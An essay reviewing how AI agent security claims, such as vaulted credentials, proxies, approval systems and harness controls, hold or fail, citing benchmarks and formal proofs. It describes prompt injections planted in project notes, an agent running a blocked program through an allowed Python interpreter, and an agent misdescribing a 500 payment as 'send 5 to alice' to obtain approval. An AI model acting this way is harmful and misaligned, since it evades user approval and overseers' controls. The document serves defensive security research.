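According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Having the compiler refuse certain file names would not have solved this, because someone would have had to update the list whenever a sensitive file appeared in SYSX, and some users had good reason to send output there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence for a different purpose.

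Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a file the customer was allowed to write to. The compiler would use that capability for the output and its own for the statistics. Giving the compiler the name BILL would not let the customer overwrite that file, because a name would carry no permission.

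An agent with a broker is in the compiler's position. It takes instructions from its user and from the text it reads, and the proxy adds the same authority to a request whichever of them prompted it. How often this leads to harm depends partly on the model. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. Using a different set of attacks, Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. The two tests aren't comparable, but the second suggests that an operator who switches to a cheaper model may make misuse more likely, even though the claim about credentials would stay true.

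P therefore leads to Q only if at least five assumptions hold.

### Assumption 1: the credential permits only what the task needs

Hiding a token from the model doesn't narrow the token's permissions, so the claim can stay true while its justification fails if the token permits more than the agent needs. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki from April 2026, gives the example of a Slack token that allows both reading channels and posting messages. The vault couldn't limit the token to reading, so the operator had to do that when setting up the connection with Slack.

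Operators can follow Anthropic's documentation and still give an agent too much access. Anthropic advises customers to give GitHub tokens the minimum permissions, but it lists the same permission, "repo", for cloning a private repository and for creating a pull request (a proposal to change the code). An agent that only needs to read private code would therefore get a token that can also propose changes. The developer reference *Managed Agents* points to a newer type of GitHub token with a separate read-only permission.

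*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) illustrates how much a token's scope matters when one agent hands part of a task to another. It tests 2,000 randomly generated cases in which an attacker takes over the second agent, or sub-agent, in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. When the main agent passed on a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, with all its permissions, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in every case. When a broker instead issued a new token limited to the sub-agent's task, the attacker could reach 1.5 actions on average.

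The contrast follows largely from how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the environment. An unrestricted token can reach everything in the environment, so 8,100 is the environment's size, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks. They work for a company that sells agent security, and they accept that the ratio depends on these choices. Their main point is that the reach of the scoped tokens stays the same as the environment grows. They used no live model, so the study doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed in taking over a sub-agent.

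Keeping a token secret is different from limiting its scope. If a broker hid the broad token from the sub-agent but attached it to every request the sub-agent made, P would be true, but the attacker could still perform all 8,100 actions.

Even a narrowly scoped token may permit more than its owner expects. Anthropic notes that this scoping relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with such a token, and that Claude keeps getting more capable.

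### Assumption 2: the proxy limits operations and destinations

The justification fails when a harmful request fits the proxy's rules, and many agent frameworks have few rules. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three control which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a call, such as the account or the amount.

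Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this on a mock payments system with a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's money. A scripted call to the tool, standing in for a compromised model's output, named an attacker's account. LangChain's normal process executed the call because the tool was on the agent's list and the account number had the right format. The call contained no secret, so keeping credentials in a vault would not have prevented it.

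Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed a simple comparison with the spending limit. An operator-approved list helps only if the model has no influence over it, because otherwise injected text could change the list to allow the call it requests.

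CapSeal builds similar limits into the broker. An agent must first request a capability, such as permission to send one type of request to one path on one server, with contents in a set format. The broker checks every later request against those terms before it adds the key. However, the evaluation doesn't show that this reduced misuse. Jin and colleagues counted authenticated actions outside the permitted scope and found none with CapSeal, but they also found none with the two systems that exposed their keys. They didn't measure misuse within the permitted scope.

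Operators can also turn limits off or set them broadly. Anthropic strongly recommends that customers restrict which servers may receive a key, but it offers an "unrestricted" setting. Even with restrictions, data can leave through an approved domain.

A tutorial from NVIDIA shows the reverse case. The user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation, so the claim that the model never sees a credential is false. When the agent then tries to push code to GitHub, the proxy blocks it because the default policy allows only reading. For this one operation, the proxy's rules protected the account even though the model had seen the token.

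### Assumption 3: responses don't return a secret

The defeater is a service that sends back the credential, or a new one that works equally well. Anthropic states that its proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. Some programs use a stored secret to obtain a temporary session token, and that token "arrives in the sandbox unredacted". This undercuts the claim that "the agent never sees your key" without making it false, because the token is a different string of characters from the key. It rebuts the broader claim that no credential enters the sandbox, since the token is itself a credential.

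The settings could, in principle, give the agent another way to read the key. If a customer doesn't specify where the key may go, Anthropic's proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in both the headers of a request, where most services expect it, and the body, which often contains text the agent is working on. An attacker could ask the agent to save a note containing the placeholder. If the service stored the note as it arrived, the note would contain the real key, and the agent could read it back. Anthropic calls the body "the broader exposure surface" and describes a setting that confines the key to the headers.

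When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the response for that secret, including several encoded forms, and masks any match. Docker warns that this "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden", because a service might, for instance, split the secret across separate fields. Docker's configurations can also include a "passthrough" option, which sends real login tokens into the sandbox.

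### Assumption 4: the proxy uses the right person's credential

The justification for this claim fails when a session runs with somebody else's access. When hi120ki stored a credential in Anthropic's console, the console displayed a warning that the whole workspace would share it, and that anyone with API key access could read data and take actions on the owner's behalf. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* included a similar warning.

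In hi120ki's example, Alice and Bob each store a token for Notion, a note-taking service, in their own vaults. Bob starts a session and names Alice's vault instead of his own. The agent then opens Notion with Alice's permissions, and Bob can read and change pages that Notion would not have let him see. No secret reaches Bob, the model or the sandbox. In the same review, hi120ki praises how the product isolates credentials, and so found P well supported and Q missing.

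hi120ki recommends that only administrators have access to the console and that everyone else use a separate interface, which identifies each user and selects that user's vault. The review comes with an open-source version of such an interface. Mix-ups are possible without a dishonest colleague too. If a session names two vaults that both hold a matching credential, Anthropic uses the first match, so the order of a list decides whose account the agent acts on.

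Shared access is sometimes intended. Claude Tag acts in a Slack channel through service accounts that belong to the agent rather than to any one person, and everyone in the channel can have it do the same things. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, saying that "what Claude can do never changes based on who asked", and suggests direct messages for data that people would rather access under their own identity. But adding someone to a channel also lets them act through every account connected to that channel.

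*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that the right question is whether the right person or organisation has authorised this specific action, within the intended scope, and not whether the agent holds a credential. By that test, Bob's session fails although every component worked as documented.

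### Assumption 5: no other route leads to the same authority

The justification fails if the AI agent has a second way into the account that avoids the broker's limits. In Docker's sandboxes, SSH can provide one, because developers also use it to send code to GitHub. By default, Docker forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs login requests with them, although configurations in Docker's newest format must also ask for it. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy a key, but it can request signatures. If the network rules allow the connection, an AI agent whose GitHub token permits only reading could therefore still push code over SSH. Jin and colleagues chose not to forward an SSH agent in CapSeal for this kind of reason, and their broker runs approved commands itself instead.

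Cloud machines can provide another route to a credential, because many of them have an internal address where any program can request the machine's own credentials. Kenney and colleagues tried two such addresses, and both requests timed out. They note that this shows only that the addresses were unreachable during the test. A later network change could open the route without any change to the vault.

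Leftover keys are a more ordinary problem. Maiti lists the most serious findings from the healthcare company's audit as fixed the same day, but several files with settings and tokens remained in the agents' workspaces. If an agent reads a key from such a file, P is false for that key, yet a supplier could still truthfully say that nobody can read the key in the vault.

### What the supplier can honestly promise

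A broker does protect the stored credential from theft, and an accurate claim should keep that promise. It should also name the remaining authority, because no amount of testing for leaked keys will reveal it. Here is a version for Alice's agent, with invented details that the operator would need to keep up to date:

A proxy outside the sandbox adds Alice's stored Slack token to the agent's requests. Neither the model nor code in the sandbox can read the token from the vault, so someone who takes control of the agent cannot copy it from there and use it elsewhere. They can still use Alice's Slack account through the agent until someone ends the session or revokes the token. The token and the proxy's rules allow the agent only to read and post messages in the sales channel, and only Alice can start a session that uses her token. The proxy does not remove secrets from Slack's responses, and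 these protections do not cover secrets that people paste into the conversation or leave in files, or any other login available in the sandbox.

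## Proofs that still hold after their assumptions fail

Besides describing a design, a supplier can try to prove that it is secure. Such a proof shows that Q follows from P and the assumptions A1 to An, but not that the assumptions hold in the customer's running system. If someone changes a setting and makes A2 false, the proof is still correct, but it no longer gives the customer a reason to believe Q.

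Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, distinguishes consistent assumptions, which some possible system could satisfy all at once, from assumptions that the deployed system does satisfy. Gopinath gives an example of two assumptions that conflict: an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, and the agent may remove every means of revoking it. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a designer who assumed both could prove that the agent is safe and also that it isn't.

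A designer can show that assumptions are consistent by describing one system that satisfies them all. Somebody has to examine the deployed system to show that it meets them, and may have to examine it again after it changes.

Even when every assumption is met, a proof guarantees only the property in its conclusion. In one of Gopinath's formal examples, two agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor signs only totals of 5 or less. One agent spends 2, the other receives permission to act alone, and the supervisor signs the total of 2. The second agent then spends 6. The system checks that the new total of 8 is within the budget and commits the spending without asking the supervisor. Spending stays within the budget throughout, as proved, but the supervisor's signed record still shows 2, and the supervisor would have refused to sign 8.

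### The Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could read traffic that WPA2 was meant to protect. Researchers had already published proofs about WPA2's main parts, and the attack did not contradict any of them.

A laptop and a router agree on an encryption key through an exchange called the four-way handshake:

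1. The router sends the laptop a random number.
2. The laptop picks its own random number, derives a key from both numbers and a secret based on the network password, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router derives the same key and sends a message telling the laptop to install it.
4. The laptop installs the key and sends a confirmation, after which the router installs the key too.

After deriving a key, a device must install it before using it to encrypt. Installing the key also resets a counter. The device encrypts each packet with the key and the current counter value, and the encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key.

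The danger of repetition comes from the way the cipher works. A key and a counter value together produce a fixed stream of bits, k, which the device combines with the message using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. Suppose a device encrypts two messages, m1 and m2, with the same k. An eavesdropper then has:

**c1 = m1 ⊕ k and c2 = m2 ⊕ k, so c1 ⊕ c2 = m1 ⊕ m2.**

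An eavesdropper who knows or guesses m1 can calculate m2 without ever learning the key.

Vanhoef and Piessens caused this repetition by blocking the laptop's confirmation in step 4. When no confirmation arrives, the router resends its message in case the first copy was lost. The laptop then installs the same key again, resets its counter and encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

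As Vanhoef (2017) noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, researchers had proved that the key negotiated in the WPA2 handshake stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. The key did stay secret during the attack. But the encryption needed counter values that never repeat, and the handshake proofs did not model when, or how often, a device installs the key. The two results therefore guaranteed that traffic was protected only if a device never reset the counter for a key already in use.

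In the terms used for agents, P was "an attacker cannot learn the key" and Q was "an attacker cannot read the traffic". The missing assumption was already false before 2017, because the Wi-Fi standard itself allowed keys to be reinstalled. P had therefore never implied Q, and even a device that implemented the standard correctly was likely to be vulnerable.

The fix was to stop devices from reinstalling a key and resetting its counter, but this took more than one attempt. According to Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger's *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their first countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own countermeasures and IEEE's and proposed further changes, which led IEEE to add new countermeasures to its draft standard.

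Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode that had enabled some of the attacks. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a security property or an attack that breaks it. Earlier Tamarin models usually assumed perfect encryption, meaning that an attacker can decrypt a message only with the key. The new model instead let the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The model reproduced the known attacks when the countermeasures were left out, and Tamarin proved that with certain countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. This was the first formal argument that the patched design is as secure as claimed.

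### Binding an approval to an action

There can be a similar gap between what a person approves and what an agent does. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill studied this gap in *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), using proofs, simulations and attacks on existing software. They distinguish two properties that an approval system needs.

Effect binding means the system executes exactly the action the approver's device signed. Trusted rendering means trusted code produces the approval screen from the action, except for a labelled area where the agent may give its own explanation. Two different actions must also look different on the screen.

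Existing software often lacks these properties. Kodathala and colleagues could test binding in eight agent frameworks, and in four of them the action could change after approval. For example, LangGraph and Agno executed whatever details were in the saved state when the agent resumed, so a person could approve one email and the agent could send another. The claim "a person approves every external email" might then describe the approval step accurately without ensuring that a person approved the emails actually sent.

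They also tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a server request input from the user through a form. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive interactions to a different mode.

For comparison, Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system called Agent Step-Up (ASU). A payment passes through it as follows:

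1. The agent sends the proposed payment to a gateway on a separate machine that the agent doesn't control.
2. The gateway writes a standard description of the payment, including the recipient and amount, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the description.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway made from the description.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest, using a private key that the agent cannot reach.
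5. The gateway executes the stored description once. If the agent resubmits the payment with different details, the gateway refuses.

### Three hypotheses and 53 lemmas

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin with an agent entirely under an attacker's control. Their main result, that the person approved whatever action the gateway executed, depends on three hypotheses:

- The person decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
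- Only the owner of the phone can register the first signing key for an account.
- The approval page is honest, so the card it shows matches the message it asks the phone to sign. The phone's signing system doesn't display that message itself.

Tamarin checked 53 lemmas, which are individual statements to verify or refute, across ASU and six weaker designs. All 53 had the expected result. For some lemmas, that result was an attack, because they described protections that a design was expected to lack, so the total is not a count of security properties proved for ASU.

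ASU's hypotheses were removed one at a time, keeping the same conclusions, to test whether each was needed. Without closed registration, an agent could register its own key for a new account and approve its own requests. If the page was dishonest, the user could see one card while the phone signed another.

Removing the hypothesis about the card gave the closest parallel to a security claim that stays true while its justification fails. The agent proposes a payment of 500 to an attacker but writes "send 5 to alice" as its explanation. The trusted part of the card shows the real payment, but the user relies on the explanation and taps "approve". The phone then signs the digest of the real payment, and the gateway sends the money to the attacker.

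| Lemma about ASU | Hypotheses it needs | In the payment of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved the action that the gateway executed. | All three | Fails |
| The person's phone signed the action that the gateway executed. | Closed registration | Holds |
| An outsider accepts a receipt only if the phone signed exactly that action. | Closed registration | Holds |
| The gateway executes each approval at most once. | None | Holds |

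The second row is signature binding and the third is non-repudiation, which lets an outsider confirm what the phone signed. Both still hold because the signature covers the real payment, not the agent's description of it. An operator could truthfully say that the user's phone signed every payment, and could produce a valid receipt for this one. In a dispute, that receipt might count against the user who was deceived. Kodathala and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a key signed an action from the claim that a person consented to it.

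To prove a security claim, modellers have to write down the premises it needs, which gives readers a list of assumptions to check. If removing a premise allows an attack, the remaining premises aren't enough to prove the claim. The table also shows which guarantees still hold when a particular assumption fails. For example, an operator who doubts that users read the card can't justify claiming consent, but can still claim single use.

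The list may still be incomplete, because a modeller can remove only what is in the model. The early WPA2 proofs contained no premise about key reinstallation. ASU's model likewise takes for granted that different actions produce different cards, and in the software this assumption rests on a test rather than a proof. Kodathala and colleagues also trust the gateway's machine and the user's phone, and exclude attacks on either from their guarantees.

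### What happened when approvers saw the real action

The experiments compared ASU with weaker forms of approval. An attacker who changed the action after approval succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, and never succeeded against ASU. These results follow from the design, since an untied approval can be used for any action, whereas ASU executes only the stored one.

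Trusted rendering greatly reduced successful attacks, but the effect depended on who was approving. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task. When a simulated approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

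That approver compared the whole card with the user's task and never missed a difference, which makes it better than any person. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, and 54% of attacks succeeded against it with or without the trusted card. When the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the success rate fell to 5%. As in the proof, the card protected only an approver who used it. The simulation also suggests leaving the agent's explanation off the card.

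Companies can also use language models as approvers. The study tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent secretly blind-copied an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when the agent's description left out the copy, but refused when the approval request listed both recipients.

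The models caught 30% of all the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Leaving the explanation on the card hardly affected their decisions, so these models, unlike the trusting simulated approver, mostly behaved as the hypothesis requires. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none with the description alone. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, since the card revealed placeholder text in the test emails and 88 of the 103 refusals cited it. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

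An attacker can also send request after request until the approver makes a mistake. With no limits, this flooding succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences. ASU allowed one pending request per session, limited how fast an agent could ask and locked it out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The exact figures depend on how often the researchers assumed the approver would overlook a difference.

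In the experiments, approving on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over approving on a trusted screen on the agent's own machine. But all of the experiments assumed that the attacker couldn't take over that screen, so they couldn't measure how much protection a phone would offer if that assumption failed.

Every approver in the study was a simulation or a language model, so the figures don't measure how often people would catch an attack. The hypothesis that failed in the payment of 500 has therefore not been tested on people, and Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of permission prompts is a reason not to assume it holds.

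### How Conflux and the seL4 work state their assumptions

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a defence against privilege escalation, in which an agent lets somebody cause an action that they have no permission to perform. Conflux allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it. Suppose Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, and the agent also reads a document by an outsider who isn't allowed to create events. Conflux blocks the action without having to detect whether the document contained a prompt injection.

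Their theorem says that Conflux prevents privilege escalation under five assumptions:

- Every relevant action goes through the check.
- The system's records identify everyone whose input influenced the action.
- The software applies the permission rule as the theorem states it.
- The action that takes effect is the one the system checked, using current permissions.
- The system knows who influenced the action, and the list isn't empty.

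The researchers consider the assumption about records the most contestable and describe a case where it fails. An attacker controls a gateway that passes messages to the agent. The attacker lets through a harmless message from a trusted person but blocks a conflicting one from somebody else. For instance, the agent might receive Ava's message, "pay this invoice", but not Ben's, "don't pay, it's a forgery". The records name Ava as the author but omit the attacker, whose choice of messages changed the outcome. Everyone in the records had permission to pay, so the check passes. The theorem remains correct, but it doesn't apply to this payment.

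Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also state the theorem's limits. Permission to make a payment doesn't guarantee that the recipient or amount is safe, and separate rules cover messages such as emails. Their reported benchmark runs only read data, so the results provide no evidence about how well Conflux stops harmful actions.

Kodathala and colleagues attach hypotheses to each lemma, so readers can see which guarantees still hold if an assumption fails, whereas Buckley and Schroeder de Witt attach all five assumptions to one conclusion. Readers can learn from their theorem that the five assumptions together are enough, but not what protection remains if one fails.

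A property may also hold in a model for reasons unrelated to the defence, and Conflux includes a tool to check for this. The tool weakens the model's rules one at a time and looks for a change that makes the property fail. If no change does, the property may follow from the way the researchers wrote the model, and they don't count it as evidence that the defence works. Their reference model for this tool has only one person, one action and one permission.

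*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) relies on other researchers' earlier proofs about seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core) that controls what each program can access. The proofs show that seL4's code matches its specification and that a program can read or change only what its capabilities allow. They apply to particular configurations, assume that the hardware and start-up are correct, and don't cover leaks through timing.

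Alhindi's prototype doesn't meet those conditions. It uses a debug build with a different scheduler, running on an emulated processor, and the software that sets up the system isn't yet verified. Alhindi acknowledges that the prototype "is not a verified deployment". A supplier using the same configuration could truthfully advertise agents that run on "a formally verified microkernel", and buyers might wrongly conclude that the proofs cover the product.

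The prototype can still provide useful protection without that guarantee. Alhindi tested gpt-4o-mini on two parts of AgentDojo, comparing agents that could call every function with agents that could call only those their task needed. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, and the kernel blocked all 2,095 attempts to call a forbidden function. However, the permissions came from the benchmark's solutions, and an operator who had to choose them before knowing the task would probably grant more.

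Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. Moving the system to a fully verified configuration would not by itself stop these payments, because seL4's capabilities control whether an agent may call the payment function, not whom it pays.

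## Experiments that switch agent security controls on and off

A proof doesn't show whether a running product meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers can test the product itself by attacking it twice, first with a security control off and then with it on, and keeping everything else the same. If the attack works only with the control off, the control probably stopped it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* for coding agents, which write and run software for developers. They first surveyed which controls the products had.

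### Supported controls and enabled controls

The survey, from October 2026, covered 40 harnesses and ten mechanisms, such as network isolation, lists of allowed commands and audit logs. Two researchers and three language models independently rated whether each harness had each mechanism, using documentation and any available source code. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed the mechanism as present in 205 and absent in 83, and left 112 unresolved. For closed-source products, 53% of entries were unresolved (69 of 130), compared with 16% for open-source ones. The raters couldn't establish for any of the 13 closed-source products whether it filters out prompt injection.

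Users have to turn on 109 of the 205 confirmed mechanisms themselves, but that number overstates the problem. Of those 109, 26 are auto-approve modes, which let an agent act without asking permission and are safer off, and 30 are read-only modes, which a developer would normally choose for a particular task. Excluding both categories, 53 of the remaining 144 mechanisms (37%) stay off until a user turns them on.

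A supplier can truthfully write "supports network isolation" about a product that leaves it off. The phrase describes only what the software can do, so a buyer still doesn't know whether the agent can send private data to a stranger. Of the six harnesses that Zhu and colleagues attacked, only OpenAI's Codex CLI had network isolation on by default. OpenAI documents that default, and Anthropic documents Claude Code's sandbox as "off by default".

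Turning a control on may not be enough either. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, separates the question of whether a control exists from whether a developer has enabled it, whether the settings are right and whether it works at runtime. Suppliers' documentation shows how an enabled sandbox can still protect less than a buyer expects:

- It may not start. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic.
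- Its settings may be loose. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the sandbox for GitHub Copilot allows outbound network access by default. In Claude Code, Yan notes, a list of allowed domains blocks nothing unless the developer also chooses a stricter setting.
- It may not cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its domain list doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a similar limit in Copilot.

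Defaults can differ within one product. GitHub's *configuring local sandbox settings* explains that Copilot's command-line version turns off local network access by default, but the Copilot app does not.

Some apparent controls are only requests to the model. Developers write rules for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as instructions. Yan extracted security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and estimated that built-in controls could enforce only about 4% to 16% of them, depending on how closely a control had to match the rule. A permission setting can block a named command, but no built-in control can check a code change for secrets. A team that wrote "never commit secrets" could truthfully say it had forbidden the agent to commit them, even though no built-in control would enforce the rule.

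### Nine controls under attack

Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials with 23 coding tasks on six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2. They tested nine of the ten mechanisms and left out audit logging, which records actions without preventing them.

In one task, the user asks for a scheduler that retries failed jobs. An attacker has planted text in the project's maintenance notes that presents harmful steps, such as emptying the job queue, as routine requirements. After the agent stops, nine automatic checks test for results the user requested, and five test for harm. The percentages below are shares of checks, not of trials, because one trial can pass several attack checks. The totals include only harnesses that the researchers could test with the controls both on and off.

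| Mechanism | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
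| Restricted file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project trust settings | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Auto-approve is the only mechanism in the table that removes a protection when turned on. With it off, a second language model reviewed the agent's permission requests, so the result doesn't measure human approval. Review worked much better in some harnesses than in others. With the same reviewer model and criteria, the attack success rate was zero in Qwen Code but 82% in Codex CLI. The reviewer saw only the actions that a harness asked permission for, which may explain part of the difference.

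In Gemini CLI, skipping review by turning on auto-approve raised task success by only 2.3 percentage points, but it raised attack success from 3% to 100%.

Against these attacks, network isolation reduced the number of successful attack checks from 137 to 2 out of 240. Of the 162 task checks lost to isolation, 161 required a network connection. In one task that needed the network, the agent had to install a software package that secretly sent data to the attacker during installation. Isolation blocked the download, which prevented both the theft and the installation the user wanted.

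Read-only mode had a similar drawback, since 347 of the 367 lost task checks required the agent to save changes, as users should expect. The evidence of its benefit is weaker, because attacks succeeded in only 10 of 120 checks without it.

Blocking dangerous commands improved the agents' work as well as their security. In Qwen Code and Copilot, the attack had made agents copy a signing key into their reports, which then failed the user's requirements. The reports met those requirements when the copying command was blocked.

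Restricting file paths had very different effects across products. It cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed it in Qwen Code. The average of 46.9% therefore isn't representative of any of the four. Zhu and colleagues don't trace the cause in each product. Their attacks used helper programs that wrote or deleted files, so some restrictions may have covered the agent's own file tools but not programs it started.

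A low attack success rate can also mean the agent did no work. When the researchers marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start, so it passed no task checks and no attacks succeeded. The other four harnesses in that comparison passed all their task checks, and their attack success rate fell from 76% to 50%.

### How an allowed command can have a blocked command's effect

In one task, planted text described running an unauthorised checking program as a required step. Qwen Code's list of allowed commands worked as designed and rejected the program. The agent completed its legitimate tests and then ran the program through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. All three harmful effects occurred, and the agent also delivered everything the user asked for. In another trial with the same settings, the agent finished the task without running the program.

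The claim "The harness blocked this command" was true even in the trial where the attack succeeded, and a log would show the rejection. It implied that the program could not run, but that followed only if no allowed command could start the program. Here that assumption was false from the start. In another deployment, it might hold until someone added an interpreter to the list of allowed commands for an unrelated job.

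Anthropic warns its customers about this gap. A Claude Code rule that denies a shell command matches the command's text, so it may miss the same program called in another form and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must not depend on a command's wording. A sandbox can block an action, such as writing to a protected folder, whichever program attempts it.

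*Metis* (2026) describes a runtime whose designers checked its permission decisions for five routes to the same kind of change: a built-in tool, a shell command, an alias, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. They tried one authorised and one unauthorised request on each route, and all ten decisions were correct. The test did not execute the changes. It could cover only routes that somebody had listed, and the designers limit their conclusion to the routes they had declared.

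An attack can also come through a channel that the control was not designed to cover. Some developers connect their agent to its model through a third-party relay. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that changing permission modes in four coding agents did not affect attacks by a malicious relay.

### Removing one check at a time

Turning off a whole control doesn't show which of its parts matter. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) examines the parts of HCP separately. HCP is Liu's own runtime, which decides whether to carry out an agent's tool calls. The main test has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. A script sends each harmful request directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the attack would get a model to send it.

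With no permission checks, all 18 attacks succeeded. HCP and a separate gateway that Liu built to enforce the same eight properties both stopped every attack and completed all 25 workflows. Because Liu designed the attacks around those properties, the perfect scores show that both systems enforce them but don't establish that the properties cover every danger.

A simpler setup that automatically declined risky requests stopped 14 attacks, but it completed only 14 of the 25 workflows.

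Liu then made 16 copies of HCP, each with one check removed, and ran every attack and workflow on each copy. The table lists the most direct test of each property. The properties don't correspond exactly to single checks, and removing the permission check affects several of them.

| Property | What Liu changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description cannot grant permission. | Only the wording of descriptions | Decisions stayed the same. |
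| Approval cannot replace permission. | Removed the approval check | No new attack succeeded, but a permitted write ran without approval in a separate test. |
| Permission applies to the resource the tool really uses. | Let the caller's description of the resource take priority | No new attack succeeded, but a separate test produced an unauthorised read. |
| Permission belongs to a particular caller. | Removed the check on who owns a data reference | 2 new attacks succeeded. |
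| Every call needs a matching, current permission. | Removed permission matching | 6 new attacks succeeded. |
| Explicit data transfers respect the data's label. | Removed the check on data categories | 1 new attack succeeded. |
| Every refusal leaves a record. | Removed the audit log | No new attack succeeded, but the evidence was gone. |
| An approval is valid once, for one request. | Removed the single-use check | 1 new attack succeeded. |

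Nine of the 16 removals let at least one new attack through. The other seven let none through, but six of them changed the result of a narrower test aimed at the missing check. The main test can miss a check's effect because another check stops the same attack or because none of the 18 attacks depends on the missing check, so deleting all seven checks would weaken the system.

Removing components separately can also show that one serves a different purpose than a buyer might assume. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that can grant an agent extra permissions during a task. Without those grants, attack success hardly changed (from 5.1% to 4.8%), but the rate of tasks completed under attack fell from 44% to 36%. The grants made the agent more useful, while other components provided the security. The *Metis* designers, by contrast, removed two protections together in one test. The harmful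 action then went through, but they point out that this doesn't show how much either protection contributed.

Liu disclaims several properties that a reader might infer from the perfect scores. HCP doesn't control every route through the operating system or an outside server. It can't confine malicious code running in its own process, and its log isn't tamper-proof. A valid approval doesn't show that a person reviewed the action.

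Liu also tested a way around the rule on data labels. HCP refused to transfer personal data to a destination that didn't accept it. But when a caller with permission to read the data read it and then sent the same content as ordinary text, the runtime delivered it to that destination. A claim that the runtime blocks transfers of personal data to destinations that don't accept it would therefore be accurate for the explicit transfer feature but misleading about whether the data can reach them.

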